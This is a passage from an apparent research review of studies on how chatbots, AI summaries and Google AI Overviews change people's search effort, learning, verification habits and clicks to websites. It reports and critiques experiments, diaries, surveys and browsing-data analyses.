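| Connections in the final text | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Self-rated knowledge at the end, 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Self-rated certainty at the end, 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Students with AI summaries covered more of the subject but said less about how its parts fit together. They made about one connection for every four concepts, while students who wrote notes made more than one for every two. This fits the idea that people learn how facts relate by doing the consolidation themselves.

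The higher concept count is harder to attribute to learning, because the workspace stayed on the screen while students wrote. Students with summaries could find concepts there and reword them. The count may therefore measure how well each workspace served as a reference. Momeni and Hoeber acknowledge that they did not test unaided memory.

The connection count may partly reflect the format of the summaries. The researchers chose bullet points because separate claims are easier to check, but bullet points show little about how the claims relate. The gap might have been smaller if the model had written connected paragraphs. The five-minute limit probably put the note-takers at a disadvantage, because they had to start from a blank page.

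All the differences in the table were statistically significant, but the researchers made dozens of comparisons without correcting for how many they made. With 18 people in each group, they could reliably detect only very large differences. Effects found in experiments this small tend to be overestimates, so readers can be more confident in the direction of the results than in their size.

### Where the saved effort goes

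Defenders of AI summaries can argue that people will put the effort they save into harder thinking, as the Xerox designers did when software took over their grouping. Cognitive load theory is consistent with this, since people who spend less time finding their place again have more attention left for the subject.

Momeni and Hoeber came closest to observing this. Their students with summaries began searching sooner in the second session and moved more results between topics. They also corrected more bullets, an average of 5.4 compared with 2.9 in the first session. Some corrections involved thought, such as rewriting bullets to reflect their own understanding (1.0 times on average, up from 0.4) and adding connections between sources (0.6 times, up from 0.3).

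But the most common correction, at 2.1 per student, was to fix a claim that had no basis in the cited source. Nearly two fifths of the corrections therefore fixed errors that the summaries had introduced. A newer model might make fewer of these errors, which would leave students more time to think or simply mean that they edited less. Whatever deeper work these students did, their final texts still contained fewer connections than the note-takers' did.

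Other experiments found more activity without more learning. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's chatbot users spent longer on the task but did no better. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) compared a language model with search among 20 learners. The model led to richer and more nuanced exchanges, but not to broadly better learning. With so few people, the researchers could have missed a fairly large benefit.

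In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) analysed browsing data and found that the use of language models was associated with more exploration by individuals. This is consistent with people using the time they save to look further, but browsing records do not show what they understood.

The evidence that summaries help is stronger when they add to the material instead of replacing it. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues on learning from videos. People who also received an AI-generated summary or mind map did better on an immediate test than people who received neither. They still had the video to learn from, whereas a chatbot's answer usually replaces the source.

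Research on education in general is more favourable still. *The calculator analogy* reviews four meta-analyses from 2025 that associate the use of language models with moderate to large gains in achievement. But using a language model in a course can mean many things besides reading its answers instead of web pages, so these gains don't contradict Melumad and Yun's findings.

### One-sided questions

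A list of links can show people views they did not ask for, such as those of the disappointed heat-pump owner. With conversational search, people may ask only about the side they favour. But a summary can include sources they would have skipped in a list.

Sharma and colleagues tested these possibilities with 115 people in the United States. One group received links, another used a GPT-4 chat system, and a third used the same system with references. The documents behind all three were balanced, and the researchers instructed the chat systems to be neutral. Participants gave their opinion on a disputed topic, made at least three queries and wrote a short essay.

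The researchers took the percentage of each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The average was 1.5 percentage points with links, 15 with chat and 16 with chat and references. People made between three and four queries each, so the gap between links and either kind of chat is roughly half a query per person.

Chat users' queries may have been more selective partly because they were written as full sentences. Someone who supports federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, might ask a chatbot about the benefits of that funding. In a search engine, the same person might type only "sanctuary cities funding", which takes no side, but could then open only the articles that agreed with them. The measure would not count that choice because it covers queries and not clicks. The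 experiment may therefore exaggerate how much more selective the chat users were.

Asking one-sided questions did not lead people to write more one-sided essays. In all three groups, the share of sentences supporting the writer's original view was about 35 percentage points higher than the share opposing it. People's opinions also hardly changed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the neutral systems still gave fairly balanced information, whatever people asked.

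In a final test, participants read two new articles, one agreeing with their view and one opposing it, and rated their agreement with each out of 5. The gap between the two ratings was 0.8 points in the links group and 1.8 to 1.9 points in the chat groups. Chat users with references also showed a larger gap in trust than the links group. These results are hard to reconcile with the unchanged opinions and essays. Perhaps people who had asked mainly about their own side found the opposing article less familiar, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

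Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's later experiment is also somewhat reassuring, because their chatbot users came up with about as many new arguments as search users and did not score significantly lower for reasoning. But their participants had to list arguments on both sides before they searched. This may have reminded them to look for both, and people who look up a political question at home get no such reminder.

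In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues gave everyone a chat system whose model shared the user's view, opposed it or stayed neutral. People whose model shared their view asked even more one-sided questions. A model that tends to agree with its users could therefore narrow what they ask about as well as what they read. The experiment had no group with a list of links, so it cannot show whether a biased chatbot narrows people's searches more than an equally biased results page would.

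## Diaries and interviews on how people filter, choose and check

Time and workload scores can show that a search took less effort, but not which steps people skipped or why. To find out, researchers have asked people to keep diaries, think aloud as they search or describe their work afterwards. In these accounts, people using chat choose among fewer sources and open fewer pages. Whether they feel they have saved effort depends largely on how much they check and how often they have to correct the chatbot.

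### Eight days of learning about nutrition

Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) give the most detailed accounts in *Learning by Chatting?* They recruited 80 people with some interest in nutrition and meal planning and randomly assigned half to ChatGPT and half to Google. The Google users added "-ai" to every query to remove the AI Overview. On each of eight days, participants received a broad topic, such as eating healthily while travelling, and spent at least ten minutes learning about it with their assigned tool. They then wrote a diary entry about how they had searched, what they had learned and any difficulties.

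The researchers left out the first day, when people were still getting used to the diary, which left 98 entries from ChatGPT users and 140 from Google users. They sorted the entries using a model by the information scientist David Ellis, which divides information seeking into eight behaviours. The table shows how many entries described each of the most relevant behaviours.

| Behaviour described | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
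|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow question | 32 (33%) | 5 (4%) |
| Browsing with no specific need | 9 (9%) | 62 (44%) |
| Filtering by personal relevance | 43 (44%) | 68 (49%) |
| Filtering by credibility | 0 | 43 (31%) |
| Going back to a trusted source | 0 | 26 (19%) |
| Taking away facts or principles | 65 (66%) | 136 (97%) |
| Taking away a finished product, such as a meal plan | 46 (47%) | 9 (6%) |
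| Checking against another source | 3 (3%) | 27 (19%) |
| Finishing dissatisfied | 12 (12%) | 15 (11%) |

Both ChatGPT and Google users often picked out information because it suited them. One ChatGPT user who no longer ate meat concentrated on the vegetarian suggestions. But no ChatGPT entry described choosing information because its source was credible. One Google user clicked on a result from the US National Institutes of Health because they knew it was reputable. The same person found Reddit and a blog useful for tips but less helpful on the science of nutrients, and changed sources to suit the question. People reading an integrated answer have few chances to change sources this way, because the system has already chosen them.

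ChatGPT users also tended to start with narrower questions. One gave their height, weight and activity level and asked how much carbohydrate, protein and fat to eat. Another asked a general question but got a personal answer, because ChatGPT had saved their details from the day before. A personal answer may be more useful to that user, but it covers less of the subject.

People also took away different things. One Google user searched for the nutrients in a balanced meal and read on a dietitian's blog that carbohydrates should supply 45% to 65% of calories. A ChatGPT user asked much the same question and got a meal plan and an offer of a grocery list. This person had always found meal planning overwhelming and intended to keep using ChatGPT for it. That is a good result for someone who wants help with dinner, but they may be no better at planning meals themselves.

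Only three ChatGPT entries described checking something against another source, and two of those came from the same person. Three others mentioned only an intention to check. Google users described such checks more often, but still in fewer than one entry in five. They may have checked more than they reported, since someone who reads several pages during a search may not think of it as checking.

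Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the counts as measurements, because people don't write down everything they do. A few participants could also account for many of the entries. Each person contributed at most seven, so the 27 entries about checking could have come from as few as four of the 21 Google users who finished the study. The absence of filtering by credibility among ChatGPT users is harder to explain this way.

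### The effort of steering a chatbot

ChatGPT users also described monitoring their own search and trying to control it, work that ranked search mostly doesn't involve. Mittal and colleagues call this effort metacognitive load, an idea they take from *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023).

Someone who dislikes a web page can open the next one, but a chatbot user mainly has to reword the prompt, and it is hard to predict what that will change. One participant asked how to lose weight and got advice on gaining muscle as well. Another received two answers in an unfamiliar layout and began to doubt their own question. A third gave up on an answer in grams because they didn't know how to measure food that way. Asking for cups and spoonfuls instead might have fixed the problem, but the user has to think of doing so.

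Users also had to keep the conversation on topic. ChatGPT kept suggesting follow-ups about diets to one participant who was asking about science. Another had to turn down a sample meal plan while asking about something else. The longest disagreement was over whether people should see a doctor before making major changes to their diet. ChatGPT said this was good but not necessary. The participant objected and asked whether it was okay for ChatGPT to give such advice, then left the chat after getting a reply they considered evasive.

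These accounts show that steering a chat takes effort, but they don't establish whether it takes more effort than chat saves. The researchers inferred the effort from the diaries and did not ask both groups to rate it. Google users finished dissatisfied almost as often as chat users. Some of the trouble with chat came from features that a company can change, such as unrequested offers of meal plans.

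People may also check a chatbot's answers less than they should. According to *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, information that is easy to process can seem more accurate, and people who feel more confident put less effort into thinking further. A clearly written answer about heat pumps could therefore make the householder less likely to ask where its efficiency figure came from, and the householder would then record the search in a diary as easy.

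### The nutrition test and the people who dropped out

On a test at the end of the study, ChatGPT users averaged 11.62 out of 17 and Google users averaged 12.86. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .069). That p-value is from a one-sided test, which can detect only a difference in Google's favour. The more usual two-sided test would give about .14. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.4 points in ChatGPT's favour to 2.9 points in Google's.

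Google users did better on two of the nine multiple-choice questions. On one, about reading a nutrition label, 95% of Google users answered correctly, compared with 57% of ChatGPT users. Before the study, the two groups had done about equally well on it (62% and 64%). ChatGPT users complained in their diaries that they had seen no real labels, so the gap may be due more to a lack of examples than to a lack of effort. On the other, about comparing animal and plant protein, 57% of Google users and 21% of ChatGPT users answered correctly. Neither difference would be significant after a strict correction for testing nine questions.

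The study's main weakness is that most participants did not finish. Of the 40 people in each group, 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users completed it. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but the two groups of finishers may have differed. 76% of the Google users who finished had been to college or university, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT users who did.

Dropout was higher among ChatGPT users, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mittal and colleagues think it fits these users' more negative experiences, though people who left mentioned the burden of writing diaries, uploading screenshots and taking part for so long. The researchers also removed people who kept submitting poor diary entries. Someone who let ChatGPT do nearly all the work might have had little to write about, so the study may have lost some of the people who relied on it most.

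### Chat and search together

The Bing and Copilot study, *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning*, was a pilot with only five participants, all students. Each student researched the effects of urban green spaces on mental health and the use of robots in schools, using Bing for one topic and Copilot for the other, and wrote a short post on each for a class discussion.

The students did little planning with Copilot. Two pasted in the whole assignment, and two others used prompts that Copilot suggested. They also did less to combine what they found, mostly highlighting the useful parts of an answer and dropping the rest, whereas with Bing they grouped and labelled their notes. One student said they felt tired after researching even one aspect of the topic with Bing. Yet two felt they had learned more with Bing, one because they had spent longer reading and the other "because I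 have to think for myself".

Bing frustrated students early, when they had to make sense of many sources, while Copilot frustrated them later, when they wanted details that its answers lacked. Some interrupted Copilot mid-reply, reworded their prompts repeatedly or went back to ordinary search. Like the ChatGPT users in the nutrition study, these students had to work to get the answer they wanted.

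The paper reports significantly higher ratings of satisfaction, interest and enjoyment for Copilot, but it used a test meant for two separate groups, whereas the same five people rated both tools. With five people, the usual rank test for paired ratings cannot produce a p-value below .05 even if all five prefer the same tool, so the interviews are more useful than the statistics.

In *Search+Chat*, Yang, Urgo and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment that recorded what people did as well as what they said. They gave 40 undergraduates up to 40 minutes to learn about diffusion and osmosis. Half had only Bing results, while the other half also had a GPT-3.5 Turbo chat window beside the results, which automatically displayed a short explanation and a list of related concepts after each web query.

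Students with chat clicked on a median of 5 results and spent a median of 13 minutes reading web pages, compared with 9.5 results and 21 minutes for students without it. Two students clicked on no results. In a questionnaire afterwards, students said they had used chat to avoid searching, get easy-to-understand explanations, and save time and energy.

But the two groups did not differ significantly in how difficult they found the task. They also gave similar ratings for ten kinds of thinking, including tracking their progress and judging whether information was useful. This counts against a large effect on workload in either direction, although with 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate one. By chance, the students with chat had expected the task to be harder before they saw the tool, so chat may have helped them a little.

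Students with chat trusted its information less than they trusted the web results, yet they read fewer web pages than students without chat. Reading less doesn't seem to have hurt their test results. Right after the task, the typical student with chat had made 47% of the possible improvement, compared with 26% without chat. The difference was not quite significant, and it was weaker a week later. The nutrition scores went in the opposite direction, perhaps because the students in this study could still open web pages whenever they wanted.

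A later study by Urgo and others looked at what people ask a chatbot when learning about the same topic. Arguello describes it in Liu, Hoeber and colleagues (2026), *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search*. Many prompts asked for definitions or examples, which a search engine could also find. Others used a chatbot's strengths, such as clearing up a specific confusion or setting a multiple-choice test. But people also asked the chatbot what was important to know and how diffusion differs from osmosis. Students may come to understand the two ideas by working out that difference themselves, so having a chatbot do it could hurt their learning more than having it find a definition.

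### Experts who want to check everything

*Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people found integrated answers made more work for them. The researchers interviewed 21 people who had a PhD or were studying for one. Each used Google and one of three tools that wrote answers with citations: You Chat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity. They spent 40 minutes searching for answers to technical questions from their own field, thinking aloud as they went, then did the same with debated questions, such as whether zoos should exist.

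Fourteen of the 21 people complained that the answers took extra work to verify and trust. One said of comparing an answer with its source, "I would have just gone to the website in the first place." Seventeen objected that they could not select or filter the sources. One said of doing this themselves, "I would have more trust in my ability to do that." These comments fit the cost models' prediction that a summary adds work for someone who has to check every claim.

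All 21 experts found citations that did not support the statement they were attached to, which gave them good reason to check. They also knew enough about their subjects to notice when an answer was poor. Someone new to the subject might see the same citations, check none and report that the tool had saved time. Even one of the experts admitted to usually just noting that a source existed.

Venkit and colleagues counted people who raised a concern but did not compare how long tasks took with each tool, so the study does not show how much extra work there was. They were also looking for the tools' limitations and encouraged participants to examine the results in depth, which people searching at home may not do. The complaints about accuracy apply to 2024 products, but people may still want to choose their own sources even if answers become more accurate.

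Participants also wanted the tools to ask clarifying questions before answering. Several had received generic replies because the tool guessed what they meant. Asking at the start could spare users some rewording later, as the theory of conversational search predicted.

### Gathering and checking at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT. They described 936 tasks, about a third of which involved finding or working with information. The rest involved creating something or getting advice.

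Lee and colleagues conclude from the written comments that AI moves effort from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's response into the work. 111 people said AI made it easier to fetch information, while 56 said finding information took more effort because the answer could be wrong. A lawyer looking for relevant laws found that ChatGPT tended to make up material supporting the lawyer's argument, and checking took "valuable time". Another participant had to change AI-written code so much to fit their existing code that writing it themselves would have been easier.

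The ratings, however, suggest that people usually did not find checking harder with AI. For each task, they compared the effort of six mental activities with and without AI. They reported less effort with AI for recalling or finding facts in 72% of the relevant examples, and for putting ideas together in 76%. For evaluation, which includes checking quality, they reported less effort in 55% of examples and more in about 16%.

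Both results could be right if checking has become a larger share of a smaller total. Suppose a report once took 30 minutes of gathering and 10 of checking, and now takes 5 minutes of gathering and 8 of checking. Checking is slightly quicker than before, but its share of the time has risen from a quarter to more than 60%. The worker could reasonably say that the job is now mostly checking, even though it takes about a third as long.

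People may also have reported less effort because they did less checking. Participants said they had thought critically in about 59% of the examples. They were less likely to say so when they were confident in the AI, and more likely when they were confident in their own ability to do the task. Fifty-eight people mentioned lacking the knowledge to judge the answer, and 44 mentioned lacking the time. One salesperson, who risked losing their job if they missed a daily quota, had little time to think about what the AI produced.

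Lee and colleagues acknowledge that participants sometimes confused less effort in using AI with less effort in thinking critically, often when they were satisfied with the answer. The survey can't show that confidence in AI makes people think less, because people may be more confident in AI on tasks that need little thought. 72% of participants were under 35, so the results may not hold for older workers.

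### The tools people say they prefer

In the travel-planning experiment by Yang, Tan and colleagues, about 79% of the 128 participants said they would choose the GPT-4 chat tool over web search for a similar task. The share was 70% for trips that felt close, such as one next week, and 88% for trips that felt distant. Everyone had used web search first, which may have raised these figures.

The most common reason for preferring chat, given by 58 people, was that it took less work. Another 43 comments mentioned speed, and 43 mentioned how chat brought information together. People who preferred web search were more likely to want to see pictures, sources or dates. One wanted to read about other travellers' experiences, which a summary might leave out.

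People disagreed about which tool to trust. Seven chose web search because they doubted the chatbot's accuracy, but 12 chose the chatbot because they thought it was less likely to expose them to misinformation. For distant trips, people also rated the chatbot's information as more credible than the web results, although the chatbot showed no sources. The ratings for close trips did not reliably differ. People planning distant trips probably needed fewer details, and so had less reason to doubt the answer. GPT-4 seems unlikely to have known more about those trips.

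Preferences can also change with use. Mayerhofer and others found that people's confidence before a task influenced whether they picked chat or search, according to Bink and colleagues' review of earlier work. Once people had seen what chat did well, they used it more in later tasks. Yang, Urgo and colleagues describe an earlier study of ten people in which participants liked chat's concise answers but were unsure whether to trust them, particularly on subjects they knew little about.

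*From Search to Dialogue* reports a much better experience with ChatGPT than the nutrition diaries suggest. In this experiment, 120 people used both ChatGPT and Google for informal learning and rated ChatGPT higher for user experience and satisfaction. More satisfied people also gave fewer "unknown" answers in a quiz and scored higher, but satisfaction may not have helped them learn, since finding the answers could have made them satisfied. Participants in the experiment could compare the tools directly, while each person in the nutrition study used only one, for over a week. Minor annoyances, such as repeated offers of a meal plan, may matter more after several days than in the first half-hour.

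### Why diaries and workload scores disagree

People who kept the nutrition diaries reported extra mental effort with ChatGPT, whereas participants in the experiments by Stadler and colleagues and by Marois and colleagues rated chatbots as less demanding than Google. Both findings can be true. If a chatbot saves someone 15 minutes of opening and comparing pages but adds five minutes of rewording prompts, their overall workload rating should fall. In a diary about difficulties, they will still mention the rewording but are less likely to mention the pages they never had to open.

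Diaries and interviews are therefore good at showing that a kind of effort exists and what causes it. A workload score would not have shown that people were fending off unwanted meal plans. But someone's account of a frustrating conversation doesn't show how long it lasted, how often such conversations happen or whether Google would have been worse. People also can't report what they failed to notice, such as a disagreement between sources that a ChatGPT user never saw.

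People say they open fewer pages when they have chat, and the click records from Yang, Urgo and colleagues confirm it. Self-reports about checking need more caution, because people know they are supposed to check. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 114 people described comparing AI output with outside sources, but the researchers had first shown everyone examples of critical thinking that included verifying accuracy. These examples may have reminded people of checks they had made, or encouraged them to describe checks they thought they should have made.

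## Browsing records and field experiments on Google Search

Browsing records avoid some of the weaknesses of diaries and questionnaires. Software on a person's computer logs the pages they open, including pages they forget or would rather not mention, and the person chooses what to search for. These records show that people open fewer websites when Google puts an AI Overview above the links. They provide much less evidence about why, and they don't measure mental effort.

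### Pew's browsing panel

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew used browsing data from 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software, and examined the 68,879 distinct Google searches they made in March 2025. About 18% of these searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. In about 1% of visits to pages with an overview, they clicked on a source it cited. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

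These differences are correlations, because Google decides which searches get an overview. In Pew's data, 53% of searches with ten or more words produced one, compared with 8% of searches with one or two words. Someone who types "when is the next full moon" wants a single fact and might open nothing even if the page had only links and snippets, while someone who types the name of their bank will almost certainly click through to its website. Results pages with overviews could therefore get fewer clicks even if nobody read the overviews.

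Pew's researchers later tried to allow for this. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used a statistical model that took account of each query's length and wording and of how often each person tended to click. Overviews were still associated with fewer clicks and more ended sessions. But the size of the difference varied. Their estimates imply that an overview went with 48% lower odds of a click for a one-word query and about 21% lower odds for a ten-word question, although the second figure is imprecise. (The odds are the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click.)

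Chapekis and colleagues write that they cannot make causal claims. One person can ask two questions of the same length, one that a snippet would answer and one that requires reading several pages, and the model would not distinguish between them.

The researchers also relied on results from rerunning the searches in April, not on the pages people had seen. Some pages had probably gained or lost an overview by then, which would tend to make the measured gap smaller than the real one. A click counted only if the next page the person visited matched a link on the April version, so the click rates may be too low. PPC Land quotes Google's broader complaint that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

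### An experiment that hid the overviews

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned who saw AI Overviews. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a Chrome extension and searched as usual for two weeks. For 396 people, the extension only recorded what they did. For 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

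The first two groups made about 70,000 searches, and Google had an overview to show for about 42% of them. In the April draft of the paper, people opened an average of 0.38 outside websites per affected search when the overview stayed and 0.61 when the extension hid it, excluding clicks on advertisements. The share of affected searches that were zero-click, meaning the person opened no outside website from the results page, was 72% with the overview and 54% without it.

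The researchers revised the figures slightly in June. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that overviews reduced clicks by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%. According to PPC Land, searches averaged 0.37 clicks with overviews and 0.62 without, and the zero-click shares were 73% and 54%, respectively.

The searches without an overview served as a placebo test, because the extension had nothing to hide and both groups saw ordinary Google results. If the group without overviews had happened to include more people who click a lot, they would have clicked more on these pages too. In the April draft, people who normally saw overviews averaged 0.63 clicks per search and those who did not averaged 0.66, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

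After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the two groups. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that, among the roughly 60% of participants who had kept the extension, people who started seeing overviews clicked less and people who stopped seeing them clicked more.

Across all searches, including those that never had an overview, people opened 19% fewer websites per search with overviews switched on (0.52) than with them hidden (0.64). This overall drop will grow if Google shows overviews more often.

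Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Hiding one of these raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, and the first ordinary result gained the most. When the overview was lower down, hiding it made no difference (0.68 and 0.69). People may stop at the first thing that answers their question, or Google may put overviews lower on searches where people were going to click anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to move the same overview up and down the page at random.

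The June revision also divided searches by purpose. Hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per search when people were looking for information. It made no reliable difference when they wanted to reach a particular website, buy something or complete some other task, although there were far fewer of these searches. This fits the cost models' prediction that someone who only needs a link has nothing to gain from a written answer.

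Hiding an overview added 0.28 clicks per search among the people most comfortable using AI tools to look things up, compared with 0.15 among everyone else. The effect was also larger for people over 37. Trust in AI-generated information made less difference, and that difference was not statistically significant. If people skipped the links because they believed the overview, trust should have mattered more. Familiarity with reading AI-generated answers may also matter.

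The participants, recruited through Prolific, all used Chrome on desktop computers, so the results may not hold for phones. Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may not display any of an overview's sources until the user taps to see more.

### Equal ratings with and without overviews

In a survey after the two weeks, people with and without overviews both rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. If overviews made searching much easier, the group without them should have rated ease lower. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visits away from websites without measurably improving people's experience of search.

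That is a fair description of the ratings, but they are weak evidence that overviews save no effort. Each person gave one rating for two weeks of searching, and Google had no overview to show for more than half of their searches. If an overview made a search half a point easier on the five-point scale, the average benefit across all searches would be only about 0.2 points. The researchers could probably have detected a difference of that size, but perhaps not one of about 0.1 points.

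More than 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change to their search results or were not sure. This strengthens the experiment because people who knew a feature was missing might have clicked or answered differently. It also means people without overviews had no reason to compare the two versions, so if a search took longer than usual, they might have thought the question was hard.

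In a podcast interview for Seufert's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal accepted that the survey might have missed small gains in convenience. Someone might find a search slightly easier at the time but not remember this two weeks later.

The saving may also have been too small to notice. People who saw overviews made about 98 searches each in two weeks, roughly 41 of them with an overview. On those searches they opened 7.6 fewer pages in total than people without overviews. At one minute per page, the rate used in the earlier comparison, that saves less than eight minutes a fortnight. Reading all 41 overviews would take more than 18 minutes at the 27 seconds each measured in the Melbourne eye-tracking study. People at home surely skip many of them, and without an overview they would spend some of that time on snippets. Even so, the net saving could be close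 to nothing for a typical user and much larger for someone who often asks complicated questions.

The survey had no question about mental effort. The closest question was about how easy it was to find information, but a person can easily find four relevant pages and then struggle to reconcile them. A questionnaire such as NASA-TLX, given right after a few searches with an overview and a few without, would measure mental effort better.

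### People who had to use AI Mode

The experiment's third group, who were sent to AI Mode, rated Google much lower than people with ordinary Google did. According to PPC Land, their ratings were 1.14 points lower for satisfaction, 1.15 lower for information quality and 0.87 lower for ease of finding information. They also clicked on fewer websites, 0.36 per search compared with 0.53, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search.

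Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because many people in the group left. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a different one that forced Google to show plain links. The people who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, so the ratings might have been even lower if everyone had stayed.

The low ratings are also hard to interpret because AI Mode handled every search. Someone who typed the name of their bank got a chat-style answer when they wanted a link. The same person might dislike that and still find AI Mode useful for comparing a heat pump with a boiler.

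A second experiment supports this explanation. Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both* reports that in March 2026 Stephanie Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 1,100 US Chrome users to ordinary Google, Google with overviews hidden, or AI Mode for every search. They found no evidence that more people dropped out of the AI Mode group, but ratings of trust, satisfaction and usefulness fell in that group, and its click-through rate to outside websites was 18.8 percentage points lower. About 15% of the AI Mode users who answered an open-ended question mentioned difficulty reaching specific websites, including one who said that AI Mode "would tell me about the website instead".

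People in this group also made about 0.9 fewer Google search sessions a day, compared with an average of 4.0. The share using Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo rose by 11 percentage points, so at least some of them had taken their searches elsewhere. The drop in Google sessions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI Mode answered their questions faster.

After Google changed its interface during the experiment, the extension used to hide overviews stopped hiding about half of them. Among people for whom it worked, the click-through rate rose by 8.8 percentage points, in the same direction as Agarwal and Sen's result.

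### The dispute over low-value clicks

Google disputes that overviews have greatly reduced useful visits to websites. Reid (2025), who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* in August 2025 that total clicks from Google's ordinary results were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", which she defined as those where people do not quickly go back.

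Reid gave a fuller explanation in an April 2026 podcast interview, which Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* summarises. She said that overviews mostly remove "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, sees one fact and leaves, and that people who want to spend five minutes reading an article will still open it. Search Engine Journal traced the argument through three of Reid's public statements and found no supporting data in any of them.

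Agarwal and Sen could test the plausible argument that overviews mostly remove brief visits. If it were correct, those visits should have returned when the extension hid the overviews, making the average visit look worse. Search Engine Journal reports that about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without further activity, both with and without overviews. In both groups, about four in ten same-tab clicks led back to the results page, and time spent on the websites did not differ reliably between them.

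A rough calculation shows how far this is from Reid's account. With overviews, people made 37 clicks per 100 affected searches, and about 7 of those visits lasted under ten seconds. Without overviews, they made 25 more clicks. If all 25 had been brief, the share of brief visits would have risen from 18% to 51%, or to about 31% if only half had been. The actual share stayed at roughly 18%, so most of the visits that overviews removed were probably about as long as the rest.

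This does not show whether the lost visits were useful. Someone can find a shop's opening hours in five seconds, or spend five minutes on a poor article and learn nothing. The researchers also could not see whether people went on to buy anything. Sen told Seufert that Google may be measuring something different or looking at particular kinds of user, but any explanation would still have to account for the lack of a difference in these basic measures.

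Reid's claim about the total number of clicks is compatible with the experiment, because people could click less per search but search more, as Google says they do. Agarwal and Sen found no reliable change in the number of searches when they hid overviews, but their estimate was imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 fewer searches over two weeks to 12 more, compared with an average of 98. That range is consistent with overviews increasing searches by 10%. Two weeks may also be too short for people to start asking Google questions they would not have asked before.

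The two studies' figures for clicks on links inside overviews are closer than they look, because they are shares of different things. Agarwal and Sen write in an article about the experiment that these links received about 8% of all clicks. Pew's figure of 1% is a share of page visits, and is equivalent to about one in nine clicks on pages with overviews. In both studies, most people who open a website still use the ordinary results. Google has since promised clearer links in its answers, and neither study covers those changes.

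### Longer queries and the use of both tools

Reid says, without giving figures, that overviews have led people to write "meaningfully longer" queries and to describe their actual problem instead of translating it into keywords. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites data from the research firm Datos in which queries of six to nine words were growing fastest. This resembles the move to longer prompts in the experiments on cars and fact-checking, and suggests that people spend less effort splitting a question into keywords but type more.

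People also seem to be asking more follow-up questions in AI Mode, as Goodwin reported a rise in prompts per session. They may be exploring subjects in more depth or needing more attempts to get a useful answer, and we can't tell which from the number of prompts alone. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people sent to AI Mode had fewer search sessions, but each lasted 0.43 minutes longer on average.

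Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?* reports that 95% of ChatGPT users also used Google in both September 2025 and May 2026. This figure doesn't show how much they used each one. Someone who asks ChatGPT every difficult question and uses Google once a month to find their bank still counts as a user of both.

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed US households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Among 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT every week, searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for about four weeks and then fell, compared with households that started later. Between 20 and 30 weeks after adoption, searches were down by about 39% of the earlier average.

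The households chose when to start, so something else may have caused both changes. Someone looking for a job, for example, might use ChatGPT and Google heavily, then use both less after finding one. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied what happened after OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account in February 2025. Households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account began using it more, but their conventional searches did not change detectably overall. However, those that had searched relatively little before made 3.7 fewer conventional searches a week, a drop of 36%.

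The types of website these households visited may explain the difference, since a chatbot can help someone compare products but cannot replace a friend's posts. Before the change, lighter searchers had used search more to reach online tools and brands' shops, while heavier searchers had used it more to reach social media.

Earlier data also suggest that people moved some kinds of search to chatbots and kept using search engines for others. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla and colleagues of 2,041 people who adopted chatbots in 2022 and 2023. Their use of search engines hardly changed for about five months, then fell by 21.7%. Searches with question words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for a named website held steady. People may have spent the first months learning which questions a chatbot could answer well, though newer users may learn faster with better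 tools.

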